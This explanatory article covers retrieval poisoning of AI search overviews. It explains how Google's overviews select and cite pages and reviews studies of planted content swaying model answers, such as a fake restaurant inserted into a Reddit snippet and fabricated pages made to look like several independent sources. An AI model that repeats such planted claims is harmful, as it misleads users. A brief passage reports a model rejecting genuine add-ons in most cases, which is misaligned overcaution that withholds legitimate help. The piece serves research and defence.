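# Retrieval poisoning of AI search overviews

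## What an AI search overview is and what it means to poison one

An AI search overview, or AI overview, is an answer that a language model writes from web pages retrieved for a query. Search engines usually show it above their list of links. Google AI Overviews has the largest audience of these products. According to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), Google introduced it in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience and released it in the United States under its present name a year later. Anyone who can publish a web page, or add a sentence to someone else's, has some chance of influencing an overview. Retrieval poisoning means publishing or adding such content in order to influence the answer.

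Several widely used products work this way. Google also runs AI Mode, a tab in Google Search that gives longer, conversational answers. Perplexity answers questions from web searches, and the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini can search the web before they reply. In May 2026, *I/O 2026* by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put AI Overviews at over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode at over 1 billion. Google's explainer *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) had put AI Overviews at more than a billion in March 2025. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) reports 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app in August 2026 and 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT in September. These counts can't be used to rank the products, because some are weekly and some monthly, Google does not disclose how far its two search audiences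 overlap, and a chatbot's total includes people whose questions never trigger a web search.

### From the question to the finished overview

Google's guide for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which can also illustrate each step of the process: query, retrieval, selection, writing and citation.

When someone types the query, Google's systems first decide whether to write an overview. Google says it shows one where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality, and that it holds back on highly sensitive topics. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States, over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 13.7% of them returned an overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 84.3% for those that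 began with "how", as the lawn query does. Sports made up just over half of the sample, so the overall rate is a poor guide to everyday searching, though the gap between questions and other queries is probably a better one.

To produce an overview, the system may split the question into several searches and pool their results, which Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, the guide lists "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" among the possible extra searches. The system generates these searches itself, so a page about herbicides can enter the answer even though the user didn't mention herbicides.

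Next, a retriever, the part of the system that selects texts for a query, searches Google's index for matching pages, using the same core ranking systems that order the ordinary links. A page is eligible as long as Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet, the short extract that appears under a link, and the site's owner has not opted out of the AI features. The page does not have to be accurate; Google relies on its ranking systems and spam filters to control quality.

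The searches return more text than the model will use, so the system has to select. In the simplest design, it scores the texts and passes on only the k highest-scoring ones, called the top-k. These passages, the question and the operator's instructions form the context, which is the text the model is given before it writes. Outsiders cannot see how many passages reach Google's model, but they can count the links in an overview. Xu and colleagues found a median of eight per overview, with a range from one to 32. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear in the first-page results for the same query. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that overviews use a separate selection mechanism, but fan-out could produce the same pattern because each extra search has its own first page. In either case, a page can feed an overview without appearing in the first-page results below it.

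The generator, a language model, then writes the answer from this context. Google uses a customised version of its Gemini model. Basing a model's answer on retrieved text is called grounding, and the general design, in which a retriever fetches text and a model answers from it, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The aim is to make answers more current and accurate than the model could give from its training alone, but this also makes them depend on the retrieved pages. Google warned users of AI Mode that unusual searches might bring odd responses, because the answers reflect whatever relevant information is on the web. A model can sometimes discount a passage that conflicts with its training, but it may have learned nothing about a new product or a small local business to check the page against.

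The last step is to add citations, the links that accompany the answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported that in May 2026 Google began putting more of them next to the text they support. This order of steps is simplified, because the models keep searching for supporting pages while they generate the response, as Rijo explains from Google's documentation. A link may therefore lead to a page that the system found after it had written part of the answer.

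### Three conditions for poisoning

An answer counts as poisoned when someone deliberately places text to influence such answers, the system retrieves that text, and the answer changes as they intended. The text may be a false claim, persuasive wording or an instruction aimed at the model. It may fill a new page or take up one line on an existing one. Almost anyone can add such a line, because much of the web consists of user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages such as forum threads and wikis that the public can write or edit.

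An experiment at Cornell Tech illustrates all three conditions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied deep-research agents, programs that run many searches and write a long report with sources. One test query asked for the best Mexican food near Austin, Texas. The researchers added a twelve-word recommendation for a nonexistent restaurant to the search snippet of a Reddit thread about food in the city. The agent's report then listed the restaurant among real ones as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread. No live page changed, since the researchers altered the search results on their way to the agent. Unlike an overview, a deep-research agent searches in several rounds, but it depends on retrieved text in the same way.

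Each condition can fail while the others hold. A planted comment may never turn up in a search, or it may reach the model and leave no mark on the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore record separate events for every run. Exposure, written E, means that the poisoned text is retrieved and reaches the system for a given question. A mention, M, means that the report names what the attacker promotes. They count citations of the poisoned page separately, because a report can cite the page without naming the product. In their experiments no mention occurred without exposure, which gives

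Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

where the last term is the probability of a mention among exposed runs only. If the text gets through in 60% of runs and 45% of those runs name the product, the mention rate is 45% over exposed runs and 27% over all runs. Both are legitimate figures. The rate over exposed runs measures how easily the text sways the model, and the rate over all runs measures what an attacker could expect in practice.

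To show that poisoning changed an answer, a researcher has to know what the answer would have been without it. If an invented restaurant appears in the answer, that is enough evidence, because no honest page could have been the source. A real product might have appeared anyway, so the researcher needs to compare the answer with those from runs without the poisoned content.

Taken literally, the three conditions also cover much honest publishing. A toolmaker who writes an accurate page about weeding forks, hoping that overviews will draw on it, places text on purpose and may get the intended result. Marketers call this work generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI answers use it. Poisoning uses the same mechanism, but its text deceives, either about the facts or about who stands behind it. The distinction is not always clear, because a page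 can break Google's spam policy even if every sentence on it is true. Google encourages owners to make their pages useful and easy to find, but it treats separate pages for every variation of a query as spam when their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

### Hallucination, training data and search spam

AI answers can also go wrong without poisoning, and those errors need different remedies. In a hallucination, the model invents the claim. Xu and colleagues give a possible example in which an overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that none of the cited pages mentioned. The missing source is only weak evidence of invention, since the claim could still have been true or have come from the model's training. In a misreading, the model misstates what a source says. Another overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, although a cited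 page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. When an answer is poisoned, the model may have read its source correctly. Tighter grounding in sources should reduce invention, but it does not help when a source is itself false, and it may make the model repeat the falsehood more faithfully.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker's text gets into the material from which the model learns. The text changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so it can affect answers that involve no search, long after the original page is gone. Retrieval poisoning doesn't change the weights. The text must be retrieved again for each new answer, so the effect should fade once someone removes the text and the search engine updates its copy. One web page can serve both purposes. Rijo notes that opting a site out of Google's AI search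 features does not also keep it out of model training.

Classic search spam pushes a bad page up the list of links, but searchers see its title and address before they click and can skip a site that looks dubious. A poisoned overview puts the bad page's claim in the search engine's own prose, where people can read it without clicking. People seem to click less when a summary is present. EconoTimes reports that, in searches from March 2025 analysed by the Pew Research Center, searchers clicked on conventional results in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the kind of question that triggers it. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, is better evidence of cause, and it found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Spam and poisoning still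 overlap, because whatever lifts a page in the rankings also improves its chances of retrieval.

### The glue-on-pizza answer

The best-known bad overview is a good test of the definition. Within days of its American launch in May 2024, Google's overview feature suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. The advice came from a Reddit joke that Zhang and colleagues say was eleven years old.

The system retrieved a bad source, which led to the wrong answer. But this was not poisoning, because a Reddit user wrote the joke for other Reddit users about a decade before Google had overviews, and nobody planted it to influence an AI. It was also not a hallucination in the sense used above, since the model had not made the advice up. Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, made a similar distinction when she blamed that month's errors on misread queries, missed nuance and data voids, which are queries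 for which few or no reliable pages exist.

Whether bad advice came from a joker or a saboteur makes little difference to someone building a filter, which has to catch both. Intent does matter when deciding whether a live answer was poisoned. A planted comment could have produced the same overview, word for word, so an investigator cannot tell from the answer alone whether anyone meant it to happen. The investigator has to find out who placed the text, when, and preferably what they stood to gain. The pizza case does prove that a single forum comment could reach a Google overview without any help, and anyone can post a comment.

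### What a citation shows

A link beside a sentence can show only where the claim came from, and it doesn't always do that. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could collect, and for 4.1% the sources contradicted the claim or disagreed with each other. Some of the unsupported claims may be based on pages outside the comparison, which excluded social media and text behind paywalls.

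The audit measures how faithfully an overview reflects its source, without testing whether the source is right. If it had included the Reddit thread, the glue advice might well have passed, because the thread contained that advice. The invented restaurant in Austin would have passed too. When an overview repeats a planted claim exactly, the claim belongs in the audit's category for clear and direct support, along with true statements from careful pages.

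Opening the link is more likely to expose a joke than a planted passage. A person who followed the glue advice back to its thread had a fair chance of recognising the joke from its tone and the surrounding replies. In the attack procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the planted passage imitates the style of the page around it, so a visitor to the restaurant thread would find what looks like one more local recommendation.

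## How a search system chooses the pages behind an answer

To reach an answer, a planted passage has to compete with most of the public web. In its remedies opinion in the antitrust case *United States v. Google*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted an exhibit in which Google reduces one trillion web links to the 100 billion that it processes for possible indexing. Several stages of selection, each with a different test, narrow those to the about eight pages that a typical overview cites. Google does not publish the whole sequence, but much of it is known from its guide for website owners, the trial evidence and the standard design of search systems.

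### From the index to a pool of candidates

The index is the search engine's stored version of the web. Google's software visits pages, discards duplicates and keeps a processed copy of each page it selects. Retrieval normally works from that copy, so a comment added to a forum thread today can reach an overview only after Google has visited the thread again. Google visits some sites more often than others.

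The system first determines what to search for to answer a question. In January 2025, Pandu Nayak, a vice president of Google Search, demonstrated this step to the company's expert witness by typing "james allan umass" into the search box, according to notes of their conversation (U.S. Department of Justice, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak*, 2025). An internal window showed how the system expands such a query, for example by rewriting "umass" as "University of Massachusetts" and allowing for the spelling "Allen".

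In query fan-out, the model writes further searches and the system runs them in parallel, as Nikola Todorovic, a search director at Google, explained in remarks reported by Search Engine Journal. Each search has its own ranking and competing pages, so a page about vinegar sprays might rank poorly for the original lawn question but first for "remove weeds without chemicals".

The answer also depends on how well the model writes these searches. In testimony published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Microsoft's Michael Schechter gave the example of someone asking Copilot, the company's chatbot, about great pizza restaurants nearby. If Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had handled few local queries, Copilot might not know which search would bring the best results.

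### Scoring a page with a dot product

Google's traditional ranking resembled Okapi BM25, a formula that scores a page mainly by the query words it contains. It can miss a page containing "herbicide-free" when the user typed "without chemicals". Embedding retrieval avoids this problem by comparing meanings. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to place a query's embedding close to those of relevant pages. The system can compute the embeddings of all its pages in advance, so when someone searches, it only has to embed the query and find the nearest pages.

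The usual measure of nearness is the dot product. To calculate it, the system multiplies each number for the query by the corresponding number for the page and adds up the results.

In a simplified example, each text's embedding has two numbers. The first measures how much the text concerns weeds, and the second how much it concerns avoiding chemicals. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and few of them have such a clear meaning. The example query, "remove weeds without chemicals", has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the index holds three invented pages.

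| Page | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a shop's page for a vinegar spray | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 1.00 |
| B: a forum thread on chemical-free gardening | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| C: a university's guide to lawn weeds | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |

If the system passes on the top two pages (k = 2), the model receives A and B but not C. The university's guide may be the only accurate page of the three, but the score doesn't account for accuracy. It measures how well a page matches the query, and whoever writes the page controls its wording.

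A network may learn some signs of quality during training. Google trained RankEmbed, its embedding model for ranking, on search logs and on scores from people it employs to rate results. But the network cannot check whether a vinegar spray works, so a search engine has to use other evidence to find reliable pages, usually at the next stage.

### Re-ranking, passages and the final cut

Comparing embeddings is fast enough to cover a huge index. Search systems often use a fast method like this to find candidates, then apply slower, more careful methods to a much smaller set. According to Nayak's notes, Google's ranking uses more than 100 raw signals, which the company combines into a few top-level scores. One top-level score estimates a page's quality. According to the court, Google derives most of this score from the page itself but also uses PageRank, which measures how far a page is from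 a known good source. Another signal, Navboost, records which results people clicked for a given query over the past 13 months. Components called twiddlers re-order results that the system has already selected.

Re-ranking can move a good page up only if the first search returned enough pages to include it, as the toy example shows. If pages A, B and C have quality scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the system adds half of each to the page's match score, the totals are 1.05, 1.06 and 1.25. Page C, the university's guide, then comes first. But if the system has already cut the list to the two best matches, it has dropped the guide before checking its quality.

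People have also spent decades trying to fake the signals. Google once judged a page's quality partly by the number of other pages that linked to it. Advertisers responded with content farms, large sites full of worthless text written to appear in search results, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals to counter them. Nayak also said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps the user.

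The system also has to decide which part of a page to use. Google tells website owners that they don't need to break their pages into small pieces, because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. Many overview links include a text fragment, an addition to the web address that takes the reader to a particular passage. Xu and colleagues used these fragments to help find the passage Google meant to cite. Selecting passages saves space in the context, but a short passage may leave out a correction or warning that follows it on the page, and one comment can represent a whole forum thread.

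Finally, the system cuts the material to what the model can process quickly and cheaply. Eddy Cue of Apple testified about a simple version in which a search returns the first ten links and the model reads all ten.

### What *United States v. Google* revealed

The trial produced the most detailed public evidence on how Google selects pages for its AI models. The court had already ruled that Google used exclusive distribution agreements to maintain its monopoly in search. It discussed AI in its September 2025 remedies opinion because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines and the plaintiffs wanted Google to share data that might help its rivals build both.

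The court found, based on Liz Reid's testimony, that Google grounds its Gemini models with a proprietary technology called FastSearch, which produces a short, ranked list of web results from RankEmbed signals. FastSearch is quicker than Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than Google Search's fully ranked results. Google offers FastSearch to other companies only within Vertex AI, a cloud service. Those customers receive information drawn from the results but not the ranked list.

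This trade-off matters because poor search results directly lower the quality of the answer. AI products treat those results as fact, according to testimony from Schechter that the court cited.

RankEmbed works like the toy example. Nayak said it embeds the query and the document separately, then uses their dot product to retrieve and rank documents. He called it extremely fast and good on common queries, but said it can perform poorly on tail queries, the searches that few people make. Each of these searches is rare, but Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that about half, or slightly more, of what its users want to do relies on tail queries.

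The evidence on rare searches is mixed, however. The court quoted Nayak's trial testimony that RankEmbedBERT, a later version of the model, "particularly helped with long-tail queries". Both statements can be true. Google's full ranking combines RankEmbed with many other signals, so the model can help with unusual wording while other signals correct some of its mistakes. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed more heavily, so more of those mistakes may get through. This explanation is plausible, but neither document offers it. The notes are also weaker evidence than sworn testimony because they summarise a private call between Nayak, Google's expert witness and lawyers.

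The evidence does not establish that FastSearch chooses the links in AI Overviews, even though the feature runs on a version of Gemini. In its findings on grounding, the court referred to Gemini models in general and named only two specific products, the Gemini app and Vertex AI. The same two appear in Nayak's notes. Reid confirmed under questioning that the Gemini app relies on a subset of Google's search ranking through FastSearch, but that exchange did not cover AI Overviews. The court did not mention FastSearch in its separate findings on AI Overviews, where it cited testimony that the feature uses a language model to summarise the results of a search.

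Google's guide is also ambiguous, because the "core Search ranking systems" it mentions could be the full ranking or only some of its components. So FastSearch's weaknesses applied to the Gemini app at the time of the trial, but may or may not apply to overviews. The design may also have changed since then. Nayak said in early 2025 that Google was rethinking its search technology from the ground up, with language models in a larger role.

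### Retrieved, cited and influential pages

The pages a system retrieves, the pages it cites and the pages that shape its answer overlap but are not identical. A model may not use a page that the retriever found. It may also take a fact from one page while the answer links to another page with the same fact. Eli Collins of Google DeepMind testified that the Gemini app often adds links to pages that the search returned. Such a link shows that the search returned the page, but the page may not have contributed to the answer's wording.

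For weather queries, for example, Xu and colleagues found overviews that gave temperatures and wind speeds next to links to weather sites. When their software later collected those sites, the numbers often differed. They concluded that Google had taken the figures from its own structured weather data, while the sites kept changing. In their climate category, which was mostly weather queries, the cited pages supported only 48.2% of the claims, though Google may have reported the weather correctly.

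To learn which page shaped an answer, a researcher has to change what the model reads, as Zhang and colleagues did. Auditors of a live search engine can only compare the overview with the pages it cites.

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 11.0% of the extracted claims failed this comparison. That figure is best read as an upper estimate for those claims, because the researchers left out the social media and video pages that some overviews cite. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cite them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is deliberately generous, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures. The audit may also have missed some errors, because the model that split the overviews into claims left out about one fact in six.

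Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews the researchers could check, and fewer than half of the claims had support in 2.7%. Health queries had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. The share for shopping queries was 85.9% after the researchers removed those about fast-changing product trends. They found little connection between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of supported claims.

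### When overviews appear and which sites they cite

Two audits from 2026 found very different rates of Google overviews. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 13.7% of their trending queries. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, got one for 97.0% of their queries. They took 500 English queries from MS MARCO, a dataset of real Bing searches, and translated them into Chinese. Between 20 June and 10 July 2026, they sent both versions to Google and to the Chinese search engine Baidu. Google showed an overview for 97.6% of the Chinese queries. Baidu showed one for 82.0% of the Chinese queries but only 4.0% of the English ones.

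The choice of queries probably explains most of the gap. Google's trending list contains many team names and other short searches from people following the news. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 3.4% of two-word queries produced an overview, compared with 58.1% of queries with six or more words. Of the 500 MS MARCO queries, 325 asked for general knowledge, which suits a written summary. The search conditions may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues searched from Milan while logged in to a Google account, whereas Xu and colleagues used fresh browsers in Virginia several weeks earlier.

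Xu and colleagues counted 61,212 links in Google's overviews, leading to 7,479 different hosts (the site names in web addresses). YouTube received the most, with 5.5%, followed by Wikipedia with 4.4%. Facebook and Instagram had just under 4% each and Reddit 0.9%. Platforms for user-generated content received 14.2% of the overviews' links, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. Their share of overview links was higher in some categories where people look for things to buy, at 25.9% in shopping and 27.4% in cars, compared with 10.7% in health. The shopping figure is rough because it comes from only 23 overviews.

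Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the sites. They used a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings, on which Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, and all rated links on the first page averaged 0.61. But most people don't read to the bottom of the page, and the overviews' advantage disappears when only the top links are counted. The first ordinary link for each query averaged 0.78, and the overview's sources averaged 0.74 in that comparison. With the first five links, the two were almost equal. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so a careful Facebook post and a planted one get the same score.

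Baidu's overviews rely on a much narrower set of sites than Google's. Li and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few sites account for almost all appearances. The coefficient was 0.895 for Baidu's Chinese overviews, 0.500 for Google's Chinese overviews and 0.462 for Google's English ones. One host accounted for 27.1% of all appearances on Baidu, while the leading host on Google in English accounted for 5.5%. Baidu's own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer site were among its most frequent sources. Li and colleagues counted these services as separate hosts, so grouping sites by owner would have shown even greater concentration.

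*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), a separate study of 1,920 responses to health queries in 12 countries, found a similar pattern. In the United States, Google cited YouTube most often. Baidu most often cited the health site Bohe, followed by Baidu's encyclopedia and other Baidu services. Someone trying to plant text would face different targets on the two search engines. A few platforms supply a large part of Baidu's sources, and Baidu itself could police many of them, while Google's sources are spread over thousands of sites with different owners and different rules about who may post.

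Different sources can still lead to similar answers. Google's Chinese and English overviews had only 179 hosts in common out of 5,341, and Baidu's Chinese overviews shared even fewer with Google's English ones, 25 out of 3,095. Li and colleagues used embeddings to compare the answers to matching questions. The median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.81 for each pair of settings, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. However, two answers can be close in meaning by this measure and still disagree on a crucial fact.

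### How many cited pages rank in the top ten

A page can be cited in an AI overview without ranking in the top ten ordinary results, but estimates of the share of citations that come from top-ten pages differ widely. In July 2025, Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking search results and AI citations, put the share at 76% in *76% of AI Overview Citations Pull From the Top 10* (2025). Eight months later, Linehan's *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* (2026), also for Ahrefs, reported 38%, based on 863,000 search results pages and 4 million cited addresses. Xu and colleagues found 48.0% for trending queries.

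The studies measure overlap differently. Linehan looked for the same web address in the overview and the ordinary results, while Xu and colleagues looked for the same domain. If an overview cites one article from a newspaper and the top ten contains another, only Xu and colleagues count a match. Domain matching therefore gives a higher figure, all else being equal. Xu and colleagues also calculated the overlap for each overview and averaged the results, so an overview with three links counted as much as one with thirty.

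The definition of a position had little effect on Linehan's result. Linehan first counted every block on the results page, including advertisements and video boxes, and found 37.9% of cited addresses in the first ten blocks. With only the standard links counted, the figure was 37.1%. "First page" is a less precise term, because a modern results page contains far more than ten links. The first pages in Xu and colleagues' data held about 32 links on average, which helps explain why the overlap rose from 48.0% for the top ten to 70.2% for the whole first page.

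Ahrefs' drop from 76% to 38% may partly reflect a change in Google's behaviour. Google moved overviews to Gemini 3 in January 2026, and Linehan suggests that the new system may use fan-out more aggressively. But Ahrefs had also improved its software between the two studies to detect more of the links in each overview. If the older version mostly missed links to lower-ranked pages, it would have overstated the share from the top ten. Determining how much of the drop is real would require running both versions on the same overviews.

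Fan-out is still a reasonable explanation for many of the other citations, although Google does not reveal the extra searches that would confirm it. In Linehan's count of standard links, 36.7% of the cited addresses were not in the top 100 results for the user's query. In her broader count, YouTube supplied 18.2% of the citations that did not rank in the top 100. One purpose of these links, according to Google's *AI features and your website*, is to help people explore content they may not have discovered before, so some difference from the ordinary results is intentional.

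A planted page therefore doesn't need to rank in the top ten for the question someone types, but pages cited from outside the first page are not obviously less credible than the rest. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, their sites had a slightly higher average credibility score than those of the other cited pages (0.76 against 0.72). Only 3.4% of them were on platforms for user-generated content, compared with 18.5% of the cited pages whose sites also appeared on the first page.

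## Why a few retrieved pages can decide the answer

A planted page that reaches the model still has to compete with honest pages and with whatever the model learned in training. The argument that a few pages can decide the answer anyway has four premises:

1. Only a few texts enter the context.
2. When those texts contradict what the model learned in training, it usually follows the texts.
3. The model judges the relevance of a text better than its credibility.
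4. The model counts copies of a claim as independent agreement.

If all four premises hold, an attacker needs to place only a few pages among those retrieved, and the model's own knowledge offers little protection. Being dubious does little to reduce a source's influence, and a second planted page appears to confirm the first. The evidence for the first two premises is good, though both have exceptions. The third is true of only some models, and the fourth is too broad.

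### Few texts enter the context

The typical Google overview links to about eight pages, and a question that falls into a data void may have even fewer useful ones. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what one bad page can do among about that many. They paired each of 300 ordinary questions with a fabricated web page meant to produce a bad answer, such as misinformation or a disguised advertisement. Their simplest system searched once, using the user's exact words, and gave the model the top five results plus the fabricated page. With GPT-4.1-mini, 90.5% of the answers had the intended fault. The fabricated page did more damage when the model received fewer genuine results.

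The 90.5% is high partly because they kept only questions on which the page had already misled a smaller model. But weak pages also get into these sets without an attacker's help. In a separate sample of 8,933 top-ranked search results, Dong and colleagues traced 380, or 4.3%, to content farms and similarly poor sites.

Some products retrieve more than a few pages. STORM, one of the deep-research agents in the Cornell Tech study, retrieved an average of 28.4 pages per question, and Google's fan-out also pools the results of several searches. One planted sentence among 28 pages can still matter because the pages don't all influence the answer equally. Different searches often return the same pages, and a report can pick up a product's name from a single page. The Cornell results, discussed below, give some idea of how much protection a larger set provides.

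### Retrieved text against learned knowledge

When current models have only one text to draw on, they usually follow it even if it contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by a sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. How well known the subject was made little difference, as four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even for the most popular third of subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages.

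The models accepted the false sentence less often when they had first answered from memory and then saw it introduced as a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Fame also made a difference in this version, with Llama 4 Maverick giving up its answer for 84.6% of the obscure facts but only 53.8% of the famous ones. An AI overview is closer to the first version, because the model receives the passages with the question, before it has answered.

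The near-total deference in the first version is probably an upper limit for search. No honest passage competed with the false one, and the prompt did not include the sentence's source, so a model could have read it as something the user wanted it to assume. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate of deference dropped to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Search products instead encourage deference, since grounding is meant to make the model rely on what it retrieved.

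Older experiments seemed to disagree about how often models follow a supplied text over their learned answer. Jeripity Venkata reports that Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the text about 96% of the time. He attributes the gap to the quality of the texts. Longpre's team had swapped one name for another in an existing passage, which left details that still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer, as a competent attacker would.

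The main objection to this premise is that a model's training always has some influence on its answers. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that call for different kinds of knowledge. It reports that models did worse on every kind of task that required any knowledge when the text conflicted with what they had learned, including tasks in which they should simply have followed the text. Learned knowledge therefore gives a model some protection against a false claim about a famous event. The objection is much weaker for the questions an advertiser would want to influence, such as which new restaurant is best, because the model has no learned answer to them.

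### Relevance and credibility

Researchers began asking whether models weigh relevance more heavily than credibility before the current products took their present form. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein examined how a text's relevance and style affect its influence. They did not examine the effect of who the text comes from, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert point out in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). Later experiments have tested models on whole sets of conflicting pages.

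In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about organisations and events that don't exist. To rule out answers from memory, they discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Then they put one false article at the top of the first set of search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 48.4% to 16.7%. Yet several articles supported the correct answer, only one contained the false claim, and the models could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

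The models did little extra searching when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page readings per question without the article and 6.61 with it, so it rarely looked for confirmation. People using the same search tool answered 98% of the questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur tested only a small group of people on one of the four webs, but the results are enough to show that a careful reader could find the answer.

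Part of the failure is that the model can recognise some unreliable pages but doesn't make good use of that ability when answering a question. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to pick out unreliable pages, it identified 44.2% of the fabricated ones. Reminding the same model that some pages might be unreliable made little difference when it had to answer a question from them.

Schuster and colleagues contradicted this premise by showing that models do respond to a claim's source. They gave 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, product or place. They labelled the tables with different sources and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred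 both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

But labels are easy to invent, and the models in that experiment gave fictional agencies and newspapers weight because of their names. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested invented sources in search. The study took 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology and replaced some of the ten search results with invented pages that recommended a chosen product or service. When a single invented page was made to look like an institution's own, the 13 models recommended its product in 14.2% of cases on average.

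Across all their attacks, Chen and colleagues found that success rates varied widely by model, from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude often flagged the invented pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. The premise that a few retrieved pages can decide the answer therefore does not hold for every language model.

Claude did well in the main test, but in a second test neither it nor GPT-5.4-mini reliably distinguished good sources from bad ones. Chen and colleagues asked which "skill", an installable add-on, to use with the AI agent OpenClaw, and planted pages that promoted an invented one. Claude never recommended it, but even when all the pages were genuine, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in all ten cases and gave the command to install it, although the attack's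 success rate against it in the main test was only 0.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models search little and rely on what they learned in training. If so, GPT-5.4-mini may have resisted in the main test because its training had covered the market, which would not help with a new kind of product.

### Copies and agreement

Repetition can overturn the preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. When two users each had a table with the claim, the models' preference shifted towards the users by an average of 33.9 points. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points. When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's table. The models were responding mainly to the repeated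 text rather than to the number of people behind it.

In Chen and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, adding more copies of one planted page to the search results did not raise the success rate. When the planted pages looked like separate sources, the rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. These pages imitated different kinds of site, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum, and made the same recommendation without referring to one another.

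The two results come from very different tests. The open-weight models had to choose between two answers from short tables, without being able to reason or write a reply. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer commercial model, wrote full answers from search results. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of sources only on Gemini, so other models might respond differently to copies. Exact copies matter less in web search because Google discards duplicate pages when it builds its index.

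Models tend to treat pages that look different as independent, even when one person wrote them all. This is reasonable to a degree, because agreement among several sites is usually evidence, and a model that receives ten extracts has no direct way to check who owns the sites. But models don't always follow the majority. In Shah and Ozgur's artificial webs, several articles supported the true answer and one contradicted it, yet the models usually followed the one. They may not have opened enough of the other articles to detect the agreement.

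### Does rank within the set matter?

A high rank helps a page get into the context, but its position there seems to matter much less. Chen and colleagues placed three planted pages at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the ten results and found no significant difference in success. With only 44 questions, they could have missed a small effect.

Comparing two other experiments leads to a similar conclusion. Shah and Ozgur always put their false article first, while Dong and colleagues always put theirs last in the main tests, and both found large effects. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models trust whatever comes first, but they never tried a lower rank, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the article itself.

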